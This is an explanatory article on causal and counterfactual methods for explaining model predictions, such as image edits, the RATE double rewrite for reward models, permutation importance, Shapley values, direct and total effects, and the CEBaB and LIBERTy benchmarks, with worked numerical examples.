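Adding a patch changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless for all of the four networks trained with patches except ViT-B/16. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem, because these networks were 87% to 92% accurate on test photographs that had the same association between patches and harmless moles.

Penzel and Denzler also found that hair colour mattered in one image but hardly at all in another. They trained eight kinds of network to tell young celebrities from older ones, and saved each network after every round of training. For one young face, greying the hair changed the prediction of a pre-trained DenseNet121 in 86 of its 101 saved versions. For another young face, an edit made with the same instruction and settings had almost no effect on nearly all of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that visible make-up, which is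 strongly associated with youth in that dataset, may have outweighed the grey hair.

### Comparison with heat maps

Many explanation methods for single images produce a *saliency map*, a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction. In the fur example, a map may highlight the dog's head, but it doesn't show whether the model is responding to the colour or shape of the head, or to the ears.

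Penzel and Denzler compared their score with six such methods at predicting whether an edit would change a model's output. For the saliency methods, they measured how much the heat map changed between the original image and the edited one. They then chose a separate cutoff for each method, including their own score, to give it its best accuracy.

| Models | Accuracy of the gradient score | Accuracy of the saliency methods |
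|---|---|---|
| Unbiased cat and dog model | 86% | 85% |
| Biased cat and dog models | 82–84% | 57–68% |
| Skin-lesion models | 93–96% | 73–80% |

The near tie for the unbiased model probably occurred because its prediction seldom changed, so always answering "no change" would have done about as well. The gradient score was clearly better for the biased models.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the score uses the model's outputs on the edited images. Anyone who has those outputs can check whether the prediction changed. The saliency methods had to infer this from heat maps, which are not designed for that. The comparison does support using the score to summarize how strongly a model responds to an edit. But all six competing methods explain single images, so the accuracies don't show how the score compares with correlating attributes and predictions across a dataset.

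### Attributes nobody has named

Penzel and Denzler can test only attributes that someone has thought of. They knew about the coloured patches from earlier research, but an analyst who didn't might have edited the size and colour of the moles, found reasonable effects, and never discovered that the model relied on patches.

It is possible to let the model choose the edit instead. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, used a network that compresses a photograph into a code z and another, D, that turns the code back into a photograph. They then moved the code in the direction that lowers a classifier's output fastest:

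z_λ = z₀ − λ × ∂f(D(z₀))/∂z.

Here z₀ is the original code and λ controls the size of the move. They adjusted λ in steps until the output fell by 0.6 or began to rise again. The method measures the change from D(z₀), the decoded original code, rather than from the original photograph, so errors that the compression introduces in both pictures largely cancel out. Unlike Penzel and Denzler's method, this one requires the classifier's gradients, not just its outputs.

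Cohen and colleagues ran the edited face through classifiers for other facial attributes to find out what had changed. To test this method, they altered a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to its output. In the photograph they show, when they used the original smile classifier to remove the smile, the eyebrow classifier's output changed by only 0.01 times as much as the smile classifier's. When they used the altered classifier, the ratio was 0.97 and the eyebrows visibly changed.

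They also edited two faces to lower the output of a classifier for pointy noses. The output for rosy cheeks unexpectedly fell for both faces, while the output for smiling fell for only one. These results give an analyst new attributes to investigate, but they don't isolate the effect of any of them. If the nose, cheeks and smile all change in the same picture, measuring the effect of the cheeks requires another edit that changes only the cheeks.

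## When an edit changes more than the intended attribute

An image editor that adds trees to a littered street may also tidy the pavement. The tidying is an *off-target change*, a difference that an edit introduces in something other than the intended attribute. If the two changes don't interact, the measured result is their sum:

edit effect = effect of the intended attribute + effect of the off-target changes.

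In the hundred streets, 40 of the 50 bare scenes are littered. Suppose the editor adds trees to all 50 and also removes the litter from 30 of the littered ones. The score rises by 2 points in those 30 scenes and stays the same in the other 20, so the average edit effect is 60/50 = 1.2. Trees still have no effect on the model's score, yet the edits give the same 1.2 points as the correlation. Litter was a confounder in the original photographs because green streets in this city happen to be tidy. Here the editor creates the same association by removing litter as it adds trees, so editing more scenes would not remove it.

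Language models also change more than the intended attribute when they edit text. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite answers and reviews, and found that it nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. It sometimes made larger changes too. In one answer, an assistant said it didn't understand what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make the answer positive and change nothing else, GPT-4o explained what the Task Rabbit service is. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but much of that increase may have come from answering the question rather than from the change in tone.

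### Rewriting twice

RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, tries to make off-target changes occur on both sides of the comparison rather than prevent them. The rewriter first changes the attribute, then changes it back in its own output. The analyst compares the model's scores for the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original.

In the Task Rabbit case, the second rewrite made the tone negative again but kept the explanation of the service. Its reward was 0.094. Both rewritten versions answer the question, so the difference between their rewards, 0.014, is a better estimate of the effect of tone than the 0.031 estimated from a single rewrite.

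Write Re(x, 1) for a rewrite of x that has the attribute and Re(x, 0) for one that lacks it. If the original text has the attribute, the estimate for that text is

f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0)).

If the original lacks it, the estimate is

f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0)).

Either way, RATE subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it, then averages the differences over all the texts to estimate the average edit effect. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

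In one of the paper's examples, the attribute is whether a review's first letter is a vowel, which should not matter. The review was full of typos.

| Version | Opening words | First letter a vowel? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the double rewrite with the rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, so the 2-point difference came from the typos.

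The second rewrite doesn't have to restore the original. Another review began "My girlfriend", and GPT-4o made it start with a vowel by changing this to "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend", so the unintended change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" was in both of the versions being compared, which scored −5.2 and −5.1.

### Why the errors cancel on average

Reber and colleagues proved that two assumptions are enough for RATE to be right on average. The first is that the rewriter's errors, which can be random, follow the same distribution whether it is adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that the errors' effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one.

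Let Z stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone and E for the off-target features it may alter, such as typos. Additivity means that the score has the form g(C, Z) + h(E), where C is again 1 with the attribute and 0 without it. The double rewrite then gives

g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(E₁) − h(E₀),

where E₁ and E₀ are the off-target features of the rewritten versions with and without the attribute. Because E₁ and E₀ follow the same distribution, h(E₁) and h(E₀) have the same average and their difference averages zero. Only the attribute's effect remains. A single rewrite compares the original's typos with the rewrite's typos, and nothing makes those equal on average.

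The guarantee doesn't cover a single comparison. Suppose the attribute has no effect, but the rewriter ends half its texts, at random, with a friendly closing line that raises the model's score by 1 point. For any one answer, the double rewrite estimates the attribute's effect as 0 half the time, +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. These errors average out over thousands of answers. To explain one answer's score, someone could repeat the double rewrite many times for that answer and average the results, since the proof applies to each starting text separately.

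### Controlled tests

To test RATE on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. They varied the share of misspelled words and scored the reviews with a public reward model. Starting with a vowel should have about zero effect on the score, however many typos there are. As they added typos, the gap in average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

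This test suits RATE well. GPT-4o fixes typos almost every time in both directions, which is the easiest case for the method.

The other main test measured how a review's length affects the output of a classifier that judges whether the review is positive. There is little reason for length to matter. Reber and colleagues built 11 datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, positive and negative reviews were equally likely to be long. The association between length and positivity grew with each dataset until, in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

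The gap in averages grew with the association between length and sentiment, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The last dataset had no long negative or short positive reviews, so a regression could not have separated length from sentiment. Rewriting supplies those missing combinations. Single rewrites also did fairly well here, although their estimate drifted down as the association grew.

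An effect of zero might be easy to get by accident, so Reber and colleagues also tested helpfulness, an attribute that should matter. They estimated its effect on a reward model while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The gap in averages rose, but RATE's estimate stayed positive and much closer to constant. Outside such tests, the two methods also often disagree substantially on public reward models.

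### When the errors don't cancel

Suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on tone but drops by 1 point for awkward phrasing, and the rewriter writes natural positive answers and awkward negative ones. The positive version always scores 1 point higher, so RATE estimates that tone has an effect of 1. Rewriting twice doesn't correct this error, because only the negative version is awkward.

Something like this happened when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to sound negative. It asked whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by eye and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense for every example. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about its own edits, because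 one value of an attribute may need only a small substitution while another needs a longer or less fluent rewrite.

There is some evidence that current rewriters are better at adding a behaviour than at removing one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a reward model's preference between two answers by adding a behaviour to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Language models graded these edits for 50 pairs of answers, from 1 for a failed rewrite to 10 for a minimal edit that made only the intended change. When GPT-5 mini both rewrote and graded, edits that added a behaviour averaged 9.38 and edits that removed one averaged 7.97. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the averages were 9.44 and 8.43. The grades combine off-target changes with failures to change the behaviour at all, so they don't show how much of the difference would bias a double rewrite.

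He and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a language model first find the passages that expressed the behaviour, then telling the rewriter to edit them. The grades rose to 9.60 and 9.32 with GPT-5 mini as the grader. The procedure also dropped behaviours that did not clearly distinguish the two answers, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

The proof also requires the second rewrite to have the same distribution of errors as the first. If every rewrite makes an answer longer and the model scores longer answers higher, the second rewrite gets a higher score for its extra length. When the original answer had the attribute, the second rewrite has it too, so the estimate is too high. When the original lacked it, the estimate is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the dataset contains equal numbers of answers with and without the attribute.

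Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, avoid the second pass by rewriting the same answer once to have the attribute and once to lack it, then comparing the two results. But if the original already has the attribute, the rewriter may return it nearly unchanged, typos included, while correcting the typos in the other version. The two versions would then differ in typos as well as in the attribute, as can happen with single rewrites.

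As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues use rewriters from three companies and look for effects that appear with all of them. This should filter out effects of unintended changes that only one rewriter makes, but not effects of changes that all three make. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the rewrites change only the intended attribute.

Additivity can fail even if the rewriter makes the same errors in both directions. Suppose a reward model gives its lowest score to any answer with typos, whatever the tone, and takes off 2 points for a negative tone in clean text. If half the answers contain typos, making answers negative lowers the average score by 1 point. RATE estimates a loss of 2 points because the rewriter removes the typos from both versions of every answer. That estimate is correct for rewritten text, but not for the answers in the dataset.

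An imperfect edit also matters more when the effect under study is small. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) edits answers' formatting, wordiness or order of presentation to measure how a panel of language-model graders responds to things that shouldn't affect a grade. It proves that the error in its estimate of the graders' sensitivity is at most twice the combined systematic and sampling error, divided by the strength of the graders' real response. An off-target change with an effect of 0.2 points would hardly alter the estimate for an attribute with an effect of 5 points, but it would outweigh a real effect of 0.1 points.

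### Inputs unlike the training data

An edit that changes only the intended attribute can still mislead, because the edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. This is easiest to see in tabular data, where changing one column leaves all the others unchanged.

A common way to measure a column's importance is to shuffle its values among the rows and see how much less accurate the model becomes. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling creates impossible cases. If a medical table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who left high school before they were born.

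Hooker and Mentch show how this can go wrong with an outcome that depends on one variable, x₁, plus a little noise. A second variable, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of about 0.9 with x₁. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 such cases at a time. Almost no training case had a high x₁ and a low x₂. For such a case, each tree predicts an average taken from a region where there is data. Some trees use cases with a similar x₁ and others use cases with a similar x₂, so the forest's prediction depends on both. Shuffling x₂ creates many of these cases and makes x₂ look important.

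With neural networks, an edit that moved an input away from the training data could also produce a large change in the prediction more or less by chance, because a hundred networks trained on data of this kind agreed well near the data but much less elsewhere.

A larger simulation used ten variables, two of them strongly correlated. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other variables with the same true effect, and often above a variable with an effect 1.2 times as large. Linear regression ranked all of them correctly.

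Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing new values that fit the rest of the row or retraining the model without the variable's information. Retraining, however, doesn't show how much the original model relied on the variable. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new model. The new model could presumably get similar information from other columns, even if the original model used temperature.

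The forest in the simulation does respond to x₂ in the regions without data. Shuffling therefore shows correctly what the forest would predict there, but it misleads about what determines the outcome. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right method depends on whether someone wants to know about the model's predictions or about what determines the outcome. It compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. One version breaks the links between features, as shuffling does, and the other preserves them.

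In Chen and colleagues' main example, a bank's model has turned down loan applicants who want to know what would change its decision. The researchers trained a logistic regression on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the features to their average values in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from the version that broke the links between features. The version that preserved the links gave credit to features that the model used little or not at all. But when the aim was to find the genes that determined a simulated response to a drug, the version that preserved the links found more of them.

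The loan result doesn't fully answer Hooker and Mentch, because a logistic regression responds to each feature in the same way everywhere (on the log-odds scale), even for impossible applicants. Hooker and Mentch had already found that the problem did not affect linear models. The dispute is about flexible models, which can behave quite differently on realistic and unrealistic inputs.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) constructs such models. Its classifiers were all at least 99.5% accurate on test data but behaved differently on inputs unlike that data, and their link-breaking Shapley values were very different. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that a model's owner could manipulate the explanation without affecting ordinary decisions, by changing only how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

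These differences hardly matter for a model that will only score ordinary inputs, but they matter more for a reward model, because training can push a language model towards strange answers that score well. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Few people write like that, but a developer would want to know about this before training a language model on those scores. Wang and colleagues caution, however, that the language model may never produce such text and so never learn the habit.

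### Artefacts and adversarial changes

The editing tool can produce unrealistic images. *Threading the Needle* describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to predict "dog" when many random pixels are black. Blacking out parts of a picture to test whether they matter would then raise the score for "dog" regardless of what those parts showed.

A worse problem arises when a program uses the model's gradients to search for the edit. It can easily find an *adversarial* change, a tiny adjustment to many pixels that people may not notice but that completely changes the output. An editor that follows a written instruction and has no access to the model is less likely to make such a change by accident, though it may still leave artefacts.

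*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) keeps the search but restricts it to images that a generator can make. Like Cohen and colleagues' method, it changes the picture's compressed code instead of its pixels. On handwritten digits, it turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong, a change people can see and understand. How well the restriction keeps pictures realistic depends on the generator, which may itself produce unrealistic ones if the search moves the code too far from its starting point.

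### Checking the edits

Checking an edit means confirming that the intended attribute changed, that other things stayed the same, and that the result is realistic. Reber and colleagues mostly read the rewrites to confirm that the attribute had changed, and used the reward model itself to look for unintended changes. If a rewriter changes only sentiment, changing it and then changing it back should restore the original distribution of rewards. For a set of assistant answers, the distribution after both rewrites was noticeably different from the original.

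This check doesn't require a list of what might have changed. It can miss changes whose effects on the score offset one another, and it doesn't identify the changes it detects.

Goldwasser and Hooker, like Cohen and colleagues, identify unintended changes by running predictors of other attributes on the images before and after the edit. If an edit meant to remove a smile also changes the predicted age, it probably altered more than the smile. But a predictor trained on photographs where two attributes often occur together may confuse them, and this method misses changes to attributes that nobody labelled. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human labels to correct for unintended changes in edited faces.

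Another common measure, which *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calls minimality, is how much of the original input the edit keeps. It detects when a rewriter replaces the whole text, but a small change can still have a large effect. Correcting the typos in the film review changed only a few letters in some of its words but raised the score by 2 points.

To change the gender of the person in a short biography, Matton and colleagues have Claude Opus edit the names, pronouns and other signs of gender, then have Claude Sonnet compare the result with the original. If Sonnet rejects the edit, Opus gets one chance to correct it. Every edit must also pass automatic tests, including one for leftover gender markers and one that requires the length to be 0.75 to 1.30 times the original. The researchers discard edits that fail.

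These limits still allow a biography to grow by a quarter, which would matter for a model that responds to length. Discarding failed edits also slightly changes what the average measures, because it then covers only the biographies that the editor could edit successfully.

Language models used as checkers also make mistakes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) changed the meaning of each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "some streams" with "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. In one version of the test, another model also rephrased the other sentences in a way intended to preserve their content. The table shows how often each checker wrongly approved the passage.

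| Checker | Only the planted change | Other sentences rephrased | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| B | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| C | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| D | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The planted sentence was identical in the first two conditions, so the harmless rephrasing around it must have made the change easier to miss. Edits that leave most of the text alone are likely to make fewer off-target changes, and this result is another reason to prefer them. It also suggests giving the checker specific things to look for instead of asking for an overall verdict.

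Some disagreements about an edit come from how the analyst defines the attribute, not from the checker's errors. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the muddled reply mentions cattle's wings before saying that they can't fly. To test whether answering directly before giving context raises the reward model's score, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front. The score rose by 2.7 points. The new sentence makes the reply more direct, but also clearer and slightly longer. An analyst can count the added clarity as an off-target change or as part of answering directly.

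## What else should change when an attribute is edited

Suppose a company uses a model to score CVs, and an analyst wants to know how gender affects one woman's score. The analyst can easily change the woman's name and pronouns. But if gender partly determines how much education people get, the analyst must also decide whether to change her degree, even when the editing tool works perfectly.

Editing her gender but leaving her degree alone gives the *direct effect* of gender on the score, the part that doesn't pass through education. Also giving her the degree she would have had as a man gives the *total effect*, which includes gender's effect through education, the mediator.

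### Direct and total effects

Suppose the model gives the following scores to CVs that are otherwise identical.

| | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 4 | 6 |
| Man | 5 | 8 |

The applicant has a bachelor's degree, and as a man she would have gone on to a master's. Write f(g, d) for the score of a CV with gender g and degree d, and D(g) for the degree this applicant would have had with gender g. Then

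direct effect = f(man, D(woman)) − f(woman, D(woman)) = 5 − 4 = 1

total effect = f(man, D(man)) − f(woman, D(woman)) = 8 − 4 = 4.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, also defines an indirect effect, which changes the degree but not the gender:

indirect effect = f(woman, D(man)) − f(woman, D(woman)) = 6 − 4 = 2.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, but the total effect is 4. The remaining point appears only when both attributes change, because this model gives men more points than women for a master's degree. If it gave both the same number of points for the degree, the two effects would add up to the total.

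The direct effect can also depend on which degree the analyst holds fixed. If both versions of the CV list a master's, the effect of gender is 8 − 6 = 2. Pearl calls this a *controlled* direct effect, because the analyst chooses the degree, and calls the effect *natural* when the applicant's own degree is kept. In his example, a drug works only alongside aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not.

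Disputes about discrimination usually concern the direct effect. Pearl quotes an American court that asked what the employer would have done if the employee's race or sex had been different and "everything else had been the same". The indirect effect matters to someone who plans to hide gender from the model, because differences that arise through education would remain. The total effect measures how differently the model would have treated this applicant had she been a man from the start.

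The total effect depends on the world as well as the model. In a country where gender made no difference to education, the total effect for this applicant would be 1 with the same model. Someone who reports the total effect of 4 as the model's bias against women is including a difference in education that the model did not create.

In medicine, the total effect is easier to measure, because an ordinary drug trial can let patients take whatever aspirin they like. To measure the average natural direct effect, researchers would generally have to observe each patient both with and without the drug. For a model that reads CVs, the direct effect is easier to measure, because the CV already lists the degree and the editor can leave it unchanged. To measure the total effect, the editor would need to know what degree the applicant would have had as a man, and CVs don't include that information.

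### Letting linked attributes change

One way to get a total effect is to write down how the attributes influence one another and edit them accordingly. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a classifier that judges whether a face is young. In its causal model, age makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so making a young face old produces four pictures (with grey hair, glasses, both or neither), each weighted by its probability.

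For one woman's photograph, the classifier still classified the older face as young if it had neither grey hair nor glasses, and as old in the three versions with grey hair, glasses or both. Under the causal model, those three versions had a combined probability of 0.121, so ageing had that probability of changing the prediction. The probability was zero when the attributes were treated as unrelated.

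Across all the faces that the classifier had labelled young, the links made little difference, with probabilities of 0.972 and 0.966. They mattered more for an attractiveness classifier. Among young women without make-up whom it had labelled unattractive, adding make-up changed the prediction with probability 0.410 when the edit could also alter the appearance of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when it could not.

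These results depend on the causal model, which the analyst has to choose. Bjøru and colleagues used software to find which attributes were associated, then used a language model to decide which attribute influenced which. The resulting causal model included a link from gender to smiling, which they concede may reflect how the photographs were selected. They also treated age and gender as independent, although the two were associated in the data.

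For text, Gat and colleagues leave more of the decision about what else should change to the language model doing the rewriting. They can write the prompt to let the mediators change, which gives a total effect, or to hold them fixed along with the confounders, which gives a direct effect.

### Attributes that cannot vary alone

Some attributes can't change unless something else does. For example, a person's total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, including LDL and HDL. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes how researchers once studied heart disease by assigning diets that changed total cholesterol, and got seemingly conflicting results. It explains that raising either LDL or HDL raises the total, but LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kinds rise.

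*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) uses the term "ambiguous intervention" for setting a total without specifying how its parts change. Changing the length of an answer is ambiguous in the same way. If a reward model adds 1 point for 100 words of examples and subtracts 1 point for 100 words of disclaimers, making an answer 100 words longer could raise or lower its score by 1 point. An average over many edits would then depend on what the rewriter tends to add. Changing the amount of greenery in a photograph is similarly ambiguous, because trees that fill more of the picture must hide some wall, sky or road.

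*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that social facts, such as which university department people choose, are part of what the category of sex is, rather than effects of sex as a separate cause. Beliefs and practices are similarly part of what it is to have a religion. If so, changing someone's sex with all else equal is incoherent, because some of what should stay equal is part of what is being changed.

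*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that one must say what a social category is before discussing its effects. On one view, race consists of physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. On another, historical events and political power created it. Darkening the skin in a photograph changes race on the first view but very little of it on the second.

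Editing a CV has a definite effect on the model's score, whatever gender is. If changing "Emily" to "James" and "she" to "he" adds a point, the model responds to those words, and an employer should want to know that. The objection is to calling that point the effect of gender. That objection is more serious for the total effect, which requires gender to be separate from education and to influence it. Reporting exactly which words changed avoids much of the difficulty for the direct effect, but not for the total effect.

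### Testing explanations against human edits

To test whether explanation methods estimate effects correctly, researchers need actual effects to compare the estimates with. *CEBaB* was an early attempt to provide these for ordinary text. It started with 2,299 restaurant reviews, which paid workers rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise, while keeping everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five people checked each text, and 99% of the edits changed the intended aspect as requested.

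The difference between a model's outputs for the original review and the human-edited version served as the correct effect. For a BERT language model trained to predict star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by an average of 1.90 stars, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75. People's ratings of the reviews rose by 1.84 stars for the food edits and 0.72 for the noise edits.

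The researchers then tested how well several explanation methods could predict these effects without access to the human edits. They used matching on the aspect labels as a simple baseline. Almost every other method did worse, though one that removes an attribute from the model's internal representation tied with the baseline on one of three measures of error.

Later in 2022, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues improved on these results in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They trained a second model to imitate how the first would respond to a changed attribute, using either human edits or real reviews matched by their labels. Both versions achieved the best results on the benchmark at the time.

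Gat and colleagues then had language models write the edits. The table shows the average error for five models that predict ratings, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | One edit or match | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
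| Matching on aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The edits clearly did better than matching. But the most accurate editor was a small model trained on the same kind of human edits that defined the correct answers, so some of its advantage may have come from editing as the annotators did. The instruction to hold everything else constant was also reasonable for these reviews, because the benchmark's causal model has no links between the four aspects, which makes the direct and total effects the same.

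### A benchmark with a known causal model

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to test explanations when attributes influence one another. They wrote equations that determine each attribute from the attributes that influence it, plus random noise. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, write a text from the resulting values instead of asking people to edit texts.

In the CV dataset, for example, education level runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Its equation adds numerical codes for gender, race and age group, multiplies the sum by 0.4, adds noise, and rounds the result. Before the noise, a white woman aged 33 to 44 gets 1.2, and a man of the same race and age gets 1.6. If her noise is 0.2, her total is 1.4, which rounds to 1 (a bachelor's degree), but as a man she would have 1.8, which rounds to 2 (a master's). If her noise is −0.2, the totals are 1.0 and 1.4, so she would have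 a bachelor's degree either way.

The researchers make the comparison text by keeping the noise the same, changing the chosen attribute, and recalculating every attribute that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same outline and invented personal details. The difference in the explained model's output between the two texts is the total effect for that individual.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Links between attributes |
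|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, race and age affect licence type and seniority, among others |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Disease causes the symptoms, and two symptoms affect headache |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Gender affects quality only through education |

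The study explained five models. DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 had training on the generated texts, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only received instructions.

Because these are total effects, they don't show which attributes a model responds to directly. GPT-4o's predictions changed less with gender in the CVs than those of the trained models, and Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers had trained it to ignore such attributes. But GPT-4o also responded less to education. The effects of gender and education on its predictions were both about half their effects on the real quality labels (0.21 compared with 0.37 for gender, and 0.68 compared with 1.36 for education). Since gender affects quality through education in this dataset, a weak response to education could explain the weak response to gender. The effect of nurses' race was larger on GPT-4o's predictions (0.72) than on the real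 labels (0.48).

### Matching beats edits

Toker and colleagues compared the explanation methods on two measures. The *error* is the distance between the estimated effect and the correct one, averaged over three distance measures, so 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* is how often a method correctly identifies which of two attribute changes has the larger effect on each class's probability, taking direction into account. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would get about 0.5.

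| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on the predicted probabilities of attributes | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on the predicted attributes themselves | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

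Some of the matching methods use encoders to turn texts into numerical summaries, then compare the summaries. The best encoder was trained to predict the same property as the explained model, such as a candidate's quality, so its summaries probably emphasised what mattered for that prediction.

Matching did better than the edits, the reverse of the result on the restaurant reviews. Every form of matching had a lower average error, and the edits ranked effects no better than guessing. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder also did better than the edits on both measures in each of the three datasets.

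Toker and colleagues argue that the earlier benchmark rewarded language models for imitating how people edit. Both people and language models usually change as little of the text as they can. LIBERTy instead uses what the data-generating process would have produced as its standard. Matches have an advantage on LIBERTy because they come from that process.

In the CV example, suppose 60% of women have a bachelor's degree and 40% a master's, while 30% of men have a bachelor's and 70% a master's. Suppose also that no woman would have had less education as a man. Then half the women with a bachelor's would have had a master's as men, and the average total effect for women with a bachelor's is halfway between 1 and 4, or 2.5 points.

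An edit that changes only gender gives 1. Comparing one of these women with many men of the same race and age gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1, because the men's degrees already reflect the effect of gender on education. This is too high because it ignores what we can infer about her from her degree, but it is closer to the correct value of 2.5 than the edit's 1.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Several of the results don't fit this explanation well. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other attribute, so editing one of them doesn't require changing anything else. Yet the edits had their highest error, 0.67, on this dataset.

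Matching on predicted attributes also requires all the other attributes to agree, with at most one exception. In the CV example, it would compare the woman with men who also have a bachelor's degree and would give 1, as the edit does. Matching still performed better than the edits on average.

The researchers also tried four editing prompts on the CVs, with the three trained models. They describe the prompt that let mediators change as the best, but its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt meant to keep all the other attributes the same. The comparison isn't clean, because the second prompt also allowed adjustments for consistency. Still, if failing to update linked attributes were the main problem, permission to change them should have helped more.

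The comparison may have favoured matching for other reasons. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the correct comparison texts and the texts available as matches, but Gemini wrote the edits. A model that responds to style could therefore react to an edit for reasons unrelated to the attribute. The matching methods also averaged over three matches, while the edits were not averaged. On the restaurant reviews, averaging over ten matches instead of one had lowered the error of matching by 0.06 to 0.13. That is less than the 0.21 gap between the edits and the best matching method, but similar to the gaps between the edits and the other matching methods.

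The correct comparison texts also contain extra changes. In one example, LIBERTy changes a marketing applicant's background from low to medium socioeconomic status, and GPT-4o's new statement adds the claim that she has led teams. LIBERTy counts the effect of that claim as part of the effect of her background, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data. An editor that changed only the sentence about her background could get a worse score because it made fewer changes.

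Toker and colleagues reply that the texts needn't resemble the real world exactly, because the benchmark tests whether a method correctly describes the model. They also had people check the texts. On average, these reviewers found 94% of the intended attribute values, though only 85% in the CVs, and rated the comparison texts 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of explanations for models that read such texts, but weaker evidence about text written by people, where attributes and style may be linked in ways that no one has specified in an equation.

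The best matching method's advantage also depended on the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3 but 0.48 for GPT-4o. DeBERTa-v3 is the same kind of network as the method's encoder and had learned the same task. For GPT-4o on the CVs, the edits had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder, though the encoder ranked the effects slightly better.

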